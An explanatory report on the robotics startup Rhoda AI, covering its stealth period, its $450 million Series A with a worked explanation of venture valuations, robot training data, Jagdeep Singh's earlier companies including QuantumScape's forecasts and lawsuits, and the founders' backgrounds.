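# Rhoda AI: its stealth period, its leadership under Jagdeep Singh, and its $450 million Series A

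## What Rhoda AI is, and the terms needed to follow its story

Rhoda AI is a robotics company in Palo Alto, California, that develops software for robots that handle objects in factories and warehouses. It also builds its own robots. Five people, including chief executive Jagdeep Singh, founded the company in 2024, according to Stock Analysis' *Rhoda AI Stock*. It works for manufacturers and logistics operators on jobs such as unloading heavy parts from shipping containers and processing returned goods. On March 10, 2026, after 18 months out of public view, Rhoda AI issued a press release announcing a $450 million funding round and a robot foundation model called FutureVision. The round valued the company at $1.7 billion, according to Sriram's Reuters article *Rhoda AI raises $450 million at $1.7 billion valuation*. A robot foundation model is a large neural network that developers train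 on broad data and then adapt to many robots and tasks. FutureVision is based on what Rhoda calls a Direct Video Action (DVA) model, which learns mainly from internet video, predicts the next moments of a scene as video and converts the prediction into robot movements.

### How a venture round works

A young company with little revenue usually funds itself by selling new shares to investors in rounds. The first, the seed round, typically pays a small team to find out whether an idea works. The Series A is next and is conventionally the first large round, followed by Series B, C and so on. Simplify's *Rhoda AI*, a job site's profile of the company, describes a typical Series A as funding growth at a startup that already has a product and some customers, and gives $15 million as the industry standard. Rhoda raised $450 million, thirty times that. Other robotics companies have also departed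 from the usual sizes, so a round's name indicates little beyond its place in the sequence. Genesis AI, which also builds both robots and the models that run them, raised $105 million in its seed round, according to *Genesis AI is in talks to raise about $500m for its robot brains* (Dina, 2026).

An invented company, Plover Robotics, shows the arithmetic. Its founders own all 8 million shares. A seed investor pays $2 million for 2 million new shares, at $1 each. Plover now has 10 million shares, so at that price the whole company is worth $10 million. This is the post-money valuation, because it counts the cash that has just come in. Subtracting the $2 million gives the pre-money valuation of $8 million. Two relations hold in every round:

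- post-money valuation = pre-money valuation + new money
- new investors' share of the company = new money ÷ post-money valuation

A year later Plover's prototype works, and investors agree to a pre-money valuation of $80 million for the Series A, or $8 for each of the 10 million existing shares. Plover sells 2.5 million new shares for $20 million, which makes the post-money valuation $100 million. The new investors own 20%. The seed investor's stake falls from 20% to 16% and the founders' from 80% to 64%, although each of their shares is worth eight times what it was.

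Several investors usually share a round. The lead investor negotiates the price and terms, normally puts in the largest sum and often takes a board seat. Plover's lead might pay $12 million of the $20 million, and participating investors would supply the other $8 million on the terms the lead negotiated. The price therefore reflects the judgement of one firm, or a very few, even when many others invest. For example, Figure (2025), a maker of humanoid robots, named Parkway Venture Capital as the lead and listed ten other investors when it announced a Series C of more than $1 billion.

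Venture investors nearly always buy preferred shares, while founders and employees hold common shares. The most important privilege of preferred shares is the liquidation preference. If someone buys the company, preferred shareholders can either take back their original investment before common shareholders receive anything, or convert to common shares and take a proportional share of the proceeds, whichever pays more. Suppose someone buys Plover for $30 million. The Series A investors' 20% would bring them $6 million, so they take back their $20 million instead. The seed investor gets $2 million. The founders, with 64% of the shares, receive the remaining $8 million, about 27% of the price. A headline valuation is the price of the newest preferred shares multiplied by the total number of shares, including common shares with weaker rights, so it can be well above what the whole company would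 sell for.

News reports differ in whether they give a pre-money or post-money valuation. Bloomberg's *AI Robotics Lab in Talks to Nab $1 Billion* (2026) reports that Physical Intelligence, a developer of robot models, was discussing a valuation of more than $11 billion "including dollars raised", which is post-money. *Google-Backed Apptronik in Talks to Raise Funding at $5 Billion Valuation* (Drew and Roof) gives a figure "not including the new money", which is pre-money. With at least $400 million coming in, Apptronik's post-money valuation would be $5.4 billion or more. When a report doesn't specify which valuation it uses, two accounts of the same deal can seem to give different prices. In July 2026, Genesis AI was negotiating to raise about $500 million at a $3 billion valuation, according to Dina. *Genesis AI Raises $500M to Rethink Robot Learning* (Voss, 2026) reports that the round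 closed that November at $3.5 billion post-money. The difference equals the new money, so the price probably didn't change.

### What stealth hides

A startup is in stealth while it works without publicly announcing its product, its funding or most of its plans, though it need not hide that it exists. Rhoda had a name and a short public blurb saying that it was "working with select partners" and wanted to hear from people excited about hard problems. Founder Lodge's *Rhoda AI* (2026), a listing of the funding round, still carried that blurb the day after the launch. A stealth startup's investors, recruits and trial customers know more, usually under confidentiality agreements, but outsiders cannot see its technical approach, how well it works or who is paying for it.

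Some information about a company in stealth can still become public. In the United States, a company that sells shares privately under rules known as Regulation D must file a Form D with the Securities and Exchange Commission within 15 days of the first sale, and the filing is public. Innolope's *Crewdo AI Inc*, a page about an unrelated startup, shows that such a filing can reveal the amount raised ($25,000 of a $500,000 offering), a Delaware address and the name of an executive. A Form D does not give a valuation or describe the technology. Companies that want to avoid this disclosure sometimes use a different legal exemption that requires no form.

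Patent applications generally become public 18 months after filing, too late to reveal much about a company that stays hidden for only 18 months. Trademark applications become public far sooner. Rhoda AI Corporation applied to trademark its name on April 24, 2025, more than ten months before the launch. The application, which Gleanmark's *RHODA AI Trademark* reproduces, covers industrial robots for manufacturing and logistics, and an AI model "used to generate commands to a robot". Anyone who looked it up could have guessed the company's business, though nothing in the list of goods suggests internet video.

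Hiring is even harder to do in secret, because good candidates want to know what they would be working on and whether the company can pay them. The job board Clera carries an undated blurb for Rhoda that mentions over $225 million in backing, next to openings for an electrical engineer for robot hands and a "fleet response engineer". Job advertisements can also reveal what a company has not officially announced. The launch release never used the word "humanoid", but a week later, in an advertisement for a *Head of On-Robot Software* (2026), Rhoda described itself as building the foundation for "the next generation of humanoid robots". The press had already made the connection months earlier. Simplify's profile lists a Forbes article of October 15, 2025, about Rhoda and Genesis AI, with a headline about well-funded startups building humanoids in stealth.

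Founders accept these leaks because the remaining secrecy is still useful. Richer competitors learn of the approach later, and any failure happens in private. Rhoda ran a considerable risk of failure, since nobody could have promised in advance that a video model would become fast and accurate enough to steer a robot. Co-founder Andrew Wooten told Koetsier, in the interview *Rhoda AI*, that the company spent its first year and a half getting one to that point. The drawback for outsiders is that they learn the history of a stealth period largely from the people who ran it, after the fact.

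### Why robots on fixed paths fail when things move

Rhoda set out to solve a problem much older than the company. Most factory robots today replay stored movements. An engineer guides the arm through a series of positions, the controller stores them, and the arm repeats them all day with great precision. Wooten says that robots of this kind, such as those from Fanuc and KUKA, are the only ones creating economic value in factories at scale.

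These robots return precisely to a stored point, but the simplest such programs contain no information about the object that should be there. If a carton sits five centimetres to the left of where it was when the engineer taught the path, the gripper misses it or crushes a corner. Factories therefore arrange the surroundings to suit the program. Clamps hold each part in place, feeders present parts in one orientation, and fences keep people out. The founder of a humanoid-robot company told Sacra, a private-company research firm, that the robots that succeeded in the last decade could do simple tasks if someone built them "the perfect environment". According to the same interview, retrofits for traditional industrial robots take 12 to 18 months.

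That much preparation is worthwhile when a plant welds the same car door for years. It makes little sense for handling customer returns, where each box may differ in size, contents and damage. Vision software can use cameras to locate a known part and shift the stored path to match, but somebody has to foresee each kind of variation. Twenty products in ten sorts of packaging, each in one of five states of wear, make a thousand cases before counting differences in position or lighting.

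Tasks that involve contact between objects are also difficult. Voss gives the example of plugging in a cable, which takes a person about two seconds but requires a robot to locate the connector, grip it correctly and align it. Even a robot that manages this once may be no use to a factory. Jens Wiese, a former Volkswagen executive whose venture firm Leitmotif backs Rhoda, argues in the launch release that the real challenge is consistent output under production conditions. Wiese, Wooten and the founder who spoke to Sacra all have a financial stake in a solution, but their view of the problem is fairly conventional. Sriram, too, calls robots' trouble with the unexpected a longstanding problem.

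### Teleoperation, VLA models and the cost of robot data

A robot might learn from examples if nobody can write a rule for every case. In teleoperation, a person steers the robot through a task while a computer records the camera images and the joint movements. Engineers then train a neural network to produce, for each camera image, the movement the person chose. With enough varied recordings, the network can handle arrangements that nobody demonstrated exactly. SiliconANGLE's *Rhoda AI raises $450M to build foundational robotics models* (2026) describes teleoperation as the way developers currently train most robots, which must mean most robots that learn.

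A vision-language-action (VLA) model combines such recordings with general knowledge from the internet. NVIDIA's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act* defines it as a model built from a vision-language model, a network trained on images or video paired with text to produce language about what it sees. Developers then adapt that network with robot data so that it takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. NVIDIA's examples are Pi-0 and GR00T N1. VLAs are attractive because a worker can ask for "the bottle" and the model can identify it on the table, even if no teleoperator ever handled that bottle.

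The networks underlying VLAs learned to describe scenes, but not to predict how a robot's movements will change them, as NVIDIA's *Beyond VLAs* points out. Wooten likewise objects that the first stage of training teaches a VLA to reason in language, and that it learns about grasping only from the robot recordings added afterwards. On this view, a VLA's reliability is limited by the amount and variety of its robot data. It is less clear how badly VLAs do outside the laboratory. The Robot Report's *Rhoda AI exits stealth with $450M to train robots from video* (2026) reports their impressive laboratory results as fact, but attributes to Rhoda the claim that many struggle with real-world variability.

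Robot data is slow to make. People put text and video on the internet for other reasons, but each hour of teleoperation takes an hour of both a person's and a robot's time, plus time to reset the scene and discard bad attempts. Recordings are also specific to the robot that made them, because a different arm or gripper needs different joint movements. Rhoda AI, in *Causal Video Models Are Data-Efficient Robot Policy Learners* (2026), puts the collections behind VLAs and similar models at tens or hundreds of thousands of hours. Wooten mentions one announcement of 700,000 hours. At 2,000 working hours a year, 10,000 hours would occupy one operator for five years, and 700,000 hours would occupy 350 operators for a year.

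Wooten says a VLA needs about 10,000 hours of data to learn "a pretty simple task", while Rhoda's model needs eight to ten, about a thousandth as much. Part of that gap may come from comparing a dataset for many tasks with a dataset for one. Rhoda's research post presents the huge collections as attempts at a generalist robot, while Rhoda's own ten hours or so teach a particular task.

People with quite different remedies agree that robot training data is scarce. *mimic-video* (2025), a research paper on controlling robots through video models, treats robot action data as scarce and leaves its video network unchanged during robot training to reduce the amount needed. Genesis AI combines a data-collection glove with simulation. Eric Chan, Rhoda's chief scientist, called training data the fundamental problem for companies in the field on the podcast that Oitzman (2026) introduces in *Why traditional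 robotics data collection is obsolete and what replaces it*.

### Timeline, 2024 to December 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | Five co-founders start Rhoda AI. |
| About September 2024 | The stealth period begins, counting 18 months back from the launch. |
| April 24, 2025 | Rhoda AI Corporation applies for the trademark RHODA AI. |
| October 15, 2025 | Forbes publishes an article on Rhoda and Genesis AI as startups in stealth. |
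| March 10, 2026 | Rhoda leaves stealth and announces FutureVision and its $450 million Series A. |
| March 17, 2026 | Rhoda advertises for a head of on-robot software. |
| May 8, 2026 | The Robot Report releases its podcast interview with Eric Chan. |
| November 17, 2026 | Genesis AI closes its $500 million round. |
| By November 2026 | Rhoda is hiring for fleet software and, according to Simplify, has yet to launch a robot publicly. |

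## Jagdeep Singh's companies before Rhoda, from networking to QuantumScape

Jagdeep Singh had been starting technology companies for about three decades when he co-founded Rhoda AI in 2024. His main earlier companies were AirSoft, Lightera Networks, Infinera and QuantumScape. A promotional profile, The Org's *Jagdeep Singh*, credits him with accepting "big technology risk" in return for lower market risk, which means looking for products that customers would clearly want if somebody could make them work. That description fits Infinera and QuantumScape well but hardly applies to AirSoft.

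### Education and AirSoft

Singh is a diplomat's youngest son who grew up in India and Jamaica before settling in Washington, according to Voice&Data's *Jagdeep Singh*. He entered the University of Maryland at 15 and graduated four years later with a degree in computer science and economics. The university's *Venture Adventure*, a profile from around the autumn of 2020, dates the degree to 1986, but its shorter page, *Jagdeep Singh*, gives 1987. He worked at Hewlett-Packard and Sun Microsystems, began a master's degree at Stanford and took leave halfway through to start AirSoft. He finished the degree after selling the company and holds an MBA from Berkeley.

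Singh ran AirSoft from 1992 to 1996, according to The Org. Its PowerBurst software was for people who dialled in to an office network from home or on the road. A one-megabyte file took nearly five minutes to arrive over a 28.8-kilobit modem. PowerBurst kept copies of data on the user's own machine so that less had to cross the phone line. Tech Monitor reported that AirSoft advertised response times 200% to 400% better. Singh was betting mainly that many people would work remotely over slow lines, and the technical risk was modest compared with his later work.

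Shiva, a maker of remote-access equipment, bought AirSoft in June 1996 for shares worth about $65 million. Singh, AirSoft's president, became Shiva's vice-president for technology strategy. Tech Monitor put the payment at 763,900 shares, or about $85 a share, but Shiva's annual report, *Form 10-K* (1997), gives 691,587. By the end of January 1997 Shiva had 29 million shares, and those held by outside investors were worth $484 million. The share price had therefore probably fallen far below $85, and anyone at AirSoft who kept the stock would have had much less than their part of the reported $65 million.

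### Lightera Networks

After working briefly at a venture capital firm, Singh co-founded Lightera in 1998 and became its chief executive. Lightera developed an optical core switch, which sits where a carrier's main fibre routes meet and directs traffic between them. The switch was harder to engineer than AirSoft's product, but demand for it was easier to foresee because internet traffic was growing fast and carriers needed a way to manage it.

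Ciena, a maker of fibre-optic equipment, bought Lightera about a year after it started. In March 1999 Ciena agreed to pay about 20.6 million of its own shares, worth $552 million at the previous Friday's close, according to CNNfn's *Ciena sets $1B deals* (1999). Ciena's *Form 8-K/A* dates the combination to March 31. Ciena wanted to use Lightera's switch as the core of a new network design, alongside its own transmission equipment, according to *Ciena to Buy Two Firms, Launch Optical Network* (1999).

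Ciena's shareholders took on much of the remaining risk. The company had been expected to earn $0.26 a share that fiscal year, but buying Lightera and a second startup, Omnia, would leave it close to breaking even. Fiber Optics Online (1999) reported that analysts praised the strategy but short-term investors disliked it. According to Converge Digest, Singh stayed on to run Ciena's Core Switching Division. His profile at The Org says the switch, sold as CoreDirector, later brought in billions in revenue, though it gives no exact figures. Singh also started OnFiber, an optical carrier that later became part of the telephone company Qwest.

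### Infinera and the photonic chip

Singh's next company, Infinera, took far longer and needed far more money. He co-founded it with Drew Perkins and David Welch. Its *Form S-1* (2007), the registration document for its stock-market listing, dates the founding to December 2000, under the name Zepton Networks, while Smart Business gives 2001. The telecoms boom was ending then, and Singh had to raise private capital while many companies in the industry were closing.

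Long-distance fibre carries many signals at once, each as a different colour of light. To process a signal digitally at a city along the route, a carrier must convert it to electricity and then back to light. At the time, this conversion was expensive because each colour needed its own set of separate components. Carriers could save money by keeping the signal as light for the whole journey, but then they could do little digital processing on the way and had more trouble adding or removing traffic at intermediate stops.

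Infinera tried to make the conversion cheap enough to do at every stop. Its photonic integrated circuit (PIC) combined the functions of more than 60 optical components on a pair of indium phosphide chips about the size of a child's fingernail. The pair sent and received 100 gigabits per second. The approach resembled that of the electronic integrated circuit, which put many transistors on one piece of silicon.

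Such a chip is hard to make reliably. Suppose a device contains 60 elements, all of which must work, and each has a 95% chance of working. Only about 5% of the finished devices will work. If each element has a 99% chance, about 55% will. (These numbers are illustrative, not Infinera's own.) Making one good chip in a laboratory would therefore have been little evidence that the company could build a viable business. Commercial risk was lower, because carriers already bought equipment for this purpose in a market worth nearly $12 billion a year.

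Infinera began commercial shipments in November 2004, not quite four years after its founding. By the 2007 filing, it had 25 customers, including the carriers Level 3 and Qwest. It said it had shipped more 10-gigabit long-haul ports than any competitor since the third quarter of 2005. Revenue rose from $0.6 million in 2004 to $4.1 million in 2005 and $58.7 million in 2006. Infinera spread most of that revenue over time instead of recording it at delivery, so the figures lag behind shipments.

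The company also lost about $220 million over those three years. It had raised more than $330 million in venture capital, according to Semiconductor Today (2007), but had only $29.6 million in cash and short-term investments left at the end of 2006. In June 2007 Infinera sold 14 million shares at $13, above its proposed range of $10 to $12, according to Renaissance Capital's *Optical network system provider Infinera prices 14mm shares above the range* (2007). The sale raised $182 million before fees and valued the company at roughly $1.1 billion. In its first quarter as a listed company, Infinera had revenue of $58.4 million, almost as much as in all of 2006. It had a net loss of $26.1 million but an adjusted profit of $2.7 million, which excluded stock compensation and warrant costs, Semiconductor Today reported.

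Singh ran Infinera until 2009, according to The Org. The University of Maryland's shorter page wrongly says that he and his co-founders sold the company in 2010. Infinera remained publicly traded until Nokia bought it in February 2025 for $6.65 a share, about half the 2007 offering price. Investors who bought at the offering and held until the sale lost money, even though the company's technology worked. Other executives had run Infinera for some 15 years by then, so the loss is weak evidence about Singh's leadership.

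### The battery QuantumScape set out to make

Singh traces QuantumScape to his purchase of a Tesla Roadster, an early electric sports car. He liked the car but thought its battery limited it. In 2010 he founded the company with Fritz Prinz, a Stanford engineering professor, and Tim Holme, a Stanford researcher. Khosla Ventures invested the same year, according to the firm's *QuantumScape*. Volkswagen began working with the company in 2012. Some of QuantumScape's backers later funded Rhoda.

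In an ordinary lithium-ion battery, charging moves lithium ions from the positive electrode (the cathode) through a liquid to the negative electrode (the anode), where they settle into graphite. The graphite adds weight and bulk, and the ions take time to enter it. QuantumScape makes its cell without an anode. When the cell charges, lithium leaves the cathode, crosses a solid ceramic separator and forms a layer of pure metal on the other side. When the cell discharges, the lithium goes back. Without the graphite, a battery of the same size can hold more energy and charge faster. QuantumScape estimated in its *Investor Presentation* (2020) that its cells could extend a luxury car's range from 250 to 450 miles at the same battery weight.

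Researchers had long known of these advantages, but lithium metal tends to grow needles, called dendrites, that can pierce the separator and short-circuit the cell. The ceramic has to block them while letting ions through quickly. It also has to be thin and almost free of defects, since lithium can grow through a single crack. QuantumScape took until 2015 to choose a material and until 2017 to develop a process that it thought would scale. In 2018 it got a full cell to charge and discharge reliably at the rates a car needs.

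The commercial-size cell that QuantumScape demonstrated in 2020 was still a long way from a product. It had a single layer, and the company's presentation listed a multi-layer cell, better separator yield and high-volume manufacturing as the next steps. QuantumScape therefore faced a yield problem like Infinera's as well as a chemistry problem, and a car maker would need millions of cells. Singh told the University of Maryland that building a better battery was "not like software where you can do things more quickly".

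### The 2020 merger and its forecasts

By September 2020, QuantumScape had spent more than $300 million over ten years and had no revenue. On September 3, Pressman (2020) reported in *Bill Gates–backed EV battery startup to go public* that the company planned to merge with Kensington Capital Acquisition, a special-purpose acquisition company (SPAC), and raise $1 billion. A SPAC is a listed company that holds cash, has no business of its own, and exists to merge with a private company, which gives the private company a quick route to the stock market.

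Kensington held $230 million. Other investors, including Fidelity and Janus Henderson, agreed to buy $500 million of new shares at $10 each. Volkswagen was also investing more money, part of it only if QuantumScape met technical milestones. The deal gave the company an enterprise value of $3.3 billion, which excludes cash. At $10 each, its shares, about 448 million in all, were worth $4.5 billion, including $1.15 billion for the company's expected cash.

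A company going public through a SPAC could show investors detailed forecasts, which companies in ordinary public offerings generally avoid for legal reasons. QuantumScape's forecasts ran to 2028. It planned a one-gigawatt-hour pilot factory that would start producing in 2024, then a 20-gigawatt-hour expansion, then a second, much larger plant. It expected revenue to rise from $14 million in 2024 to $275 million in 2026, $3.2 billion in 2027 and $6.4 billion in 2028, when it would have the capacity to make batteries for about 910,000 cars. The $3.3 billion price was about equal to the sales forecast for 2027, so investors were paying for output seven years away, from a factory that QuantumScape had yet to build.

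The merger closed on November 27, 2020 and brought in about $680 million after costs. In its announcement, QuantumScape (2020) expected the money to last "through the start of production in the second half of 2024". In its investor presentation, the company had also said it did not expect to need to sell more shares before production began.

### The short sellers, the lawsuits and the pay award

QuantumScape's shares passed $130 in December 2020, which valued the company at about $58 billion. That was more than many established car makers were worth, although QuantumScape had not sold a battery. The price fell steeply in the following weeks as critics questioned the company's test data. Much of the argument was about how far anyone could extrapolate from small, single-layer cells. In its published discussion of the results, QuantumScape reported that such cells kept roughly 97% to 99% of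 their energy over more than 100 cycles at −10°C, and said it had not seen comparable results from any other solid-state project. Batteries usually do badly in the cold, so the results addressed a real problem, but they could not show whether a multi-layer cell would last as long or whether a factory could make one cheaply.

Scorpion Capital went much further on April 15, 2021. Scorpion is a short seller, meaning it profits when a company's share price falls. The title of its long report called QuantumScape a pump-and-dump scam and compared it with Theranos, the blood-testing company whose technology didn't work. Scorpion accused management of misrepresenting its progress, based on interviews with former employees and others. QuantumScape replied that it stood by its data.

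Scorpion's doubts about QuantumScape's timetable have held up much better than its comparison of the company with Theranos. QuantumScape shipped prototype cells to car makers in 2022, and Volkswagen's battery subsidiary, PowerCo, tested them in its German laboratory. The best cell kept more than 95% of its energy after the equivalent of over 1,000 full charges, according to QuantumScape's *Investor Presentation* (2026). One top-performing cell does not prove that the company can manufacture cells consistently, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the technology is fake.

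Shareholders had started suing before Scorpion published its report. The Stanford Securities Class Action Clearinghouse dates the main federal case to January 5, 2021. Perera (2024) reported in *QuantumScape Shareholders Seek Initial OK For $47.5M Deal* that investors alleged published articles had exposed false statements about the quality of the batteries and the tests used to measure them. QuantumScape agreed to pay $47.5 million to people who bought its securities between November 27, 2020 and April 14, 2021, the day before the Scorpion report. The court gave final approval to the settlement on January 22, 2025, according to *QuantumScape Corporation f/k/a Kensington Capital Acquisition Corp. Securities Class Action*, a page on the case by the law firm Kessler Topaz Meltzer & Check.

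A separate Delaware case concerned Kensington, the SPAC. Its shareholders could take their money back instead of joining the merger, and the plaintiff argued that Kensington and its directors had misled them as they made that choice. The alleged misstatements concerned the directors' research into QuantumScape, the company's value and its technology, according to Robbins LLP's *QuantumScape Corporation Settlement*. The case settled for $8.75 million in July 2025. The defendants denied wrongdoing, according to Claim Depot's *Kensington Capital $8.75M Stockholder Settlement*. No court ruled at trial on whether anyone had misled investors. The two settlements total $56 million, a tiny fraction of the tens of billions of dollars in market value lost after the peak.

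In December 2021, while the federal case was under way, shareholders approved an option award for Singh that could have been worth more than $2 billion. The options depended on business milestones and on share-price targets ranging from $60 to $300. Supporters could point out that Singh would get nothing from the award unless shareholders also did extremely well. The board thought these targets were reasonable to aim for, but the share price has since stayed far below even the lowest of them.

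### What QuantumScape delivered, and when

Car makers test early prototypes of a new battery, called A samples, and then B samples, which are closer to the final design, before approving cells made on production equipment. QuantumScape shipped its first A samples in 2022. The table compares the company's 2020 forecasts with what it had achieved in each year.

| Year | Forecast revenue | Forecast capacity | What happened |
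|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | None | None | First A samples go to car makers |
| 2024 | $14 million | 0.25 GWh | B samples ship in low volume; PowerCo agrees a licensing deal |
| 2025 | $39 million | 0.75 GWh | A faster separator process enters regular use; the cells power a demonstration motorcycle |
| 2026 | $275 million | 6 GWh | A pilot line opens; customer billings are $11.0 million in the first quarter and $9.8 million in the third |
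| 2028 | $6.4 billion | 91 GWh | QuantumScape plans to start a 0.1 GWh line |

The difficulty of producing the separator quickly enough caused a large part of the delay. QuantumScape had offered reassurance on this point in the 2020 presentation, since the process used types of equipment that battery or ceramics factories already ran at scale. The company later sped up the heat treatment, first with a version called Raptor, which ran about eight times as fast as the earlier process, and then with Cobra, which ran about 25 times as fast. Cobra entered regular use only in 2025, a year after the planned start of factory production.

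The cells themselves came close to what Singh had told investors to expect. QuantumScape's first commercial design, the QSE-5, stores 844 watt-hours per litre, and a B sample charged from 10% to 80% in 12.2 minutes. In 2020 the company had promised 0% to 80% in under 15 minutes, so the starting points differ, and the B sample was tested at 45°C. In September 2025 a modified Ducati racing motorcycle became the first vehicle to run on the cells.

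QuantumScape has changed its business plan more than its battery, and no longer intends to build most of the factories. Under a 2024 agreement, expanded in 2025, PowerCo can make up to 85 gigawatt-hours of the cells a year and pay royalties, including $130 million in advance if the technology progresses satisfactorily. This requires much less capital from QuantumScape, but leaves another company in control of the timing of large-scale production and most of the revenue from it.

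Singh stepped down as QuantumScape's chief executive in February 2024, several months before the date once set for production. His successor, Siva Sivaram, had joined as president the previous year from the data-storage company Western Digital. Singh remained chairman at the handover and co-founded Rhoda that same year. He had also run a small venture incubator while he was chief executive, and he was chairman of Raxium, a display company that Google later bought. Slush's *Jagdeep Singh* (2026), a conference biography, lists Raxium among the companies he founded and scaled.

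Under Sivaram, QuantumScape (2026) opened its highly automated Eagle Line in San Jose on February 4, 2026. In its first-quarter shareholder letter, the company described the line as a pilot producing initial volumes. The next phase for cars was field testing. QuantumScape's accounts still had no revenue line. The company instead reports "customer billings", which count every invoice sent to customers and partners and are not a substitute for revenue under accounting rules.

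Prior (2026) reported in *QuantumScape (NASDAQ* that QuantumScape's quarterly net loss had narrowed to $84.5 million by the third quarter of 2026, from $105.8 million a year earlier. Honda had joined Volkswagen as a named customer, and QuantumScape had introduced a battery design for AI data centres. The company was planning a production line of 100 megawatt-hours a year for 2028. That would supply about 1,000 cars a year at 100 kilowatt-hours per car, the pack size assumed in the 2020 forecast.

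The company had $819.8 million in cash and securities at the end of September, down $85 million from six months earlier. At that rate the money would last almost five years, though a new production line would use it up faster.

### How to read the record

Singh's admirers can cite his unusual ability to keep difficult projects funded. He raised private money for Infinera during a telecoms collapse, and QuantumScape had $802 million in funding commitments before it went public, much of it from Volkswagen. Both companies then got technology to work that many engineers had reason to doubt. Both also needed patient investors. QuantumScape was choosing its separator material in 2015, when an investor who insisted on revenue within five years would have closed the company.

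The case that Singh can build a business rests more heavily on Infinera. He took the company's chip from an idea to paying customers in four years, and to a leading share of one market soon afterwards. He sold AirSoft and Lightera successfully, but the larger companies that bought them took over the job of turning their products into lasting businesses. QuantumScape was still shipping samples when he left the top job after more than 13 years.

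Critics have the stronger case on timing. QuantumScape told investors in 2020 that it would be producing in 2024 and selling $275 million worth of batteries and separators in 2026. It didn't come close to either target. Part of the gap reflects the switch to licensing, but a licensing company would also have revenue by now if its partners were making cells. Singh knew that battery chemistry was slow and unpredictable, and said so in autumn 2020, but the year-by-year forecasts implied much more certainty.

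How much public investors lost depends on when they bought. Some time after QuantumScape's June 2026 annual meeting, the data service Boardroom Alpha put the company's market value at $5.7 billion, on a page about its *Form 8-K* (2025). That is a little over $9 a share, based on about 611 million shares. At that price, someone who had paid $10 in the 2020 private placement and held on had lost about 7%, while someone who had bought at $130 had lost 93%. The shares then fell 26.5% in the month to November 21, 2026, according to Prior. Singh did not set the $130 price, which was 13 times what professional investors had agreed to pay in September 2020, but his company issued the forecasts that made it seem conceivable.

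Existing shareholders' stakes also shrank. The share count has risen by more than a third since the merger, partly because QuantumScape sold more stock before reaching production, contrary to its 2020 expectation. Any Singh company will probably need another round of funding, and its investors have good reason to believe that he will raise it.

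## The stealth period: founding, early money and team

Rhoda AI probably started work in September or October 2024. Early September was 18 months before the launch, and the founders' careers fit that date well. Jagdeep Singh had stepped down as chief executive of QuantumScape in February. Gordon Wetzstein, a Stanford professor, was chief scientist of another startup until June, and his Stanford biography lists him as a co-founder of Rhoda from October. Eric Ryan Chan, now Rhoda's chief scientist, worked at the AI startup World Labs from March to September, according to The Org's *Eric Chan*.

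Founders often incorporate some time before or after they begin work, so Rhoda AI Corporation may be older or younger than the project. It existed by April 24, 2025, when it applied for its trademark, but the founders could have set it up months earlier.

Rhoda's origins are less clear. One account says the company started inside Khosla Ventures, an early backer of QuantumScape that later invested in Rhoda. A venture firm that incubates a company typically gives the founders office space, early money and help with recruiting in return for a large stake. Khosla does incubate companies, and its partner Katie Mishra focuses on incubations and early-stage investing, according to her Khosla biography, which does not mention Rhoda. Rhoda AI's launch release names Khosla only in an alphabetical list of backers, and co-founder Andrew Wooten traces the company to an idea of Chan's. Singh had also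 run his own incubator. The Khosla account is plausible, but none of these statements confirms it, so it is safer to call the firm an investor.

### The founders

Rhoda AI has five co-founders, according to Stock Analysis. Four of them are Singh, Wetzstein, Chan and Wooten, who each identified themselves as co-founders or were identified as such by a colleague. Their statements don't include the fifth co-founder's name.

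Before Rhoda, Singh chaired Raxium, a display maker that Wetzstein co-founded and Google bought. Wetzstein was with Raxium from November 2017 to May 2022. Sesame AI bought his other startup, Zinn Labs. Co-founding two companies that were acquired is unusual for a professor who never left his university post.

Wetzstein's own biography identifies him as a co-founder of Rhoda. The launch release listed him among the people leading the company but gave only his academic titles, so a reader might have taken him for an outside adviser. He is probably not a full-time employee, because he has been an associate professor continuously since 2021 and lists 13 current doctoral students. The release describes him as head of the Computational Imaging Lab, while his biography calls his group the Physical and Spatial Intelligence Lab, which appears to be a newer name for it.

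Chan is one of those 13 students. He studied mechanical engineering and computer science at Yale, and took up computer vision in the hope of teaching robots to understand their surroundings, according to NVIDIA's *Eric Ryan Chan*. He worked on simulation and control software for the Curiosity and Perseverance rovers during a 2018 internship at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and was at NVIDIA from 2020 to early 2024. He was admitted to the doctoral programme in autumn 2021, according to Stanford University's *Eric Chan*. Wetzstein's list gives no end date for him, so Chan may never have formally left the programme, and Wetzstein, his co-founder, may still formally be his supervisor.

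Wooten is Rhoda's chief product officer and leads product strategy and finance, according to RAISE Summit's *Andrew Wooten*, a conference biography. His job includes choosing the first uses for the robots. He was previously chief revenue officer of Crimson Education, which advises university applicants, and has a Stanford MBA.

None of the four made their name in robot manipulation. Chan and Wetzstein came from computer graphics and vision, and Wooten told Koetsier that the company's roots are "very much in the physical AI and model space". This helps explain why Rhoda chose video, since people who had spent years generating images were more likely than roboticists to think that robot training lacked the right kind of images.

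### Chan's research: 3D scenes from flat photographs

Wooten says the idea for Rhoda came from Chan's doctoral work, which dealt with a similar shortage. Researchers wanted to train neural networks to generate three-dimensional objects and scenes, but had little 3D data. They could build scenes in a simulator or capture real ones with special cameras, but both methods were slow and covered only a narrow range of scenes. Chan instead trained networks on ordinary photographs, which were available in enormous numbers.

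His best-known early paper, pi-GAN (2021), written with Marco Monteiro, Petr Kellnhofer, Jiajun Wu and Wetzstein, shows how this can work. A GAN, or generative adversarial network, is a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator makes images, and the discriminator is trained to tell them from real photographs. Most generators at the time produced a flat image directly, but the one in pi-GAN describes a 3D scene by producing a function that gives the colour and density at any point in space.

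To get an image, the program picks a camera position and sends a ray through each pixel into the scene. It samples points along the ray and blends their colours:

- pixel colour = sum over the points of (light that reaches past earlier points) × (opacity of this point) × (colour of this point)

Suppose a ray passes through three points with opacities of 20%, 50% and 100%. The first point contributes 20% of the pixel's colour and lets 80% of the light through. The second contributes half of that 80%, or 40%, and the third contributes the remaining 40%. Because small changes in opacity make small changes in the picture, the generator can learn the shape of the scene from its errors in the image.

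The discriminator receives only flat pictures, but the camera moves at random between them. If the generator makes a face that looks right from the front but collapses from the side, some of the pictures will look wrong. The easiest way for the generator to fool the discriminator consistently is to learn plausible shapes, and it can do this without being given a 3D model of a face.

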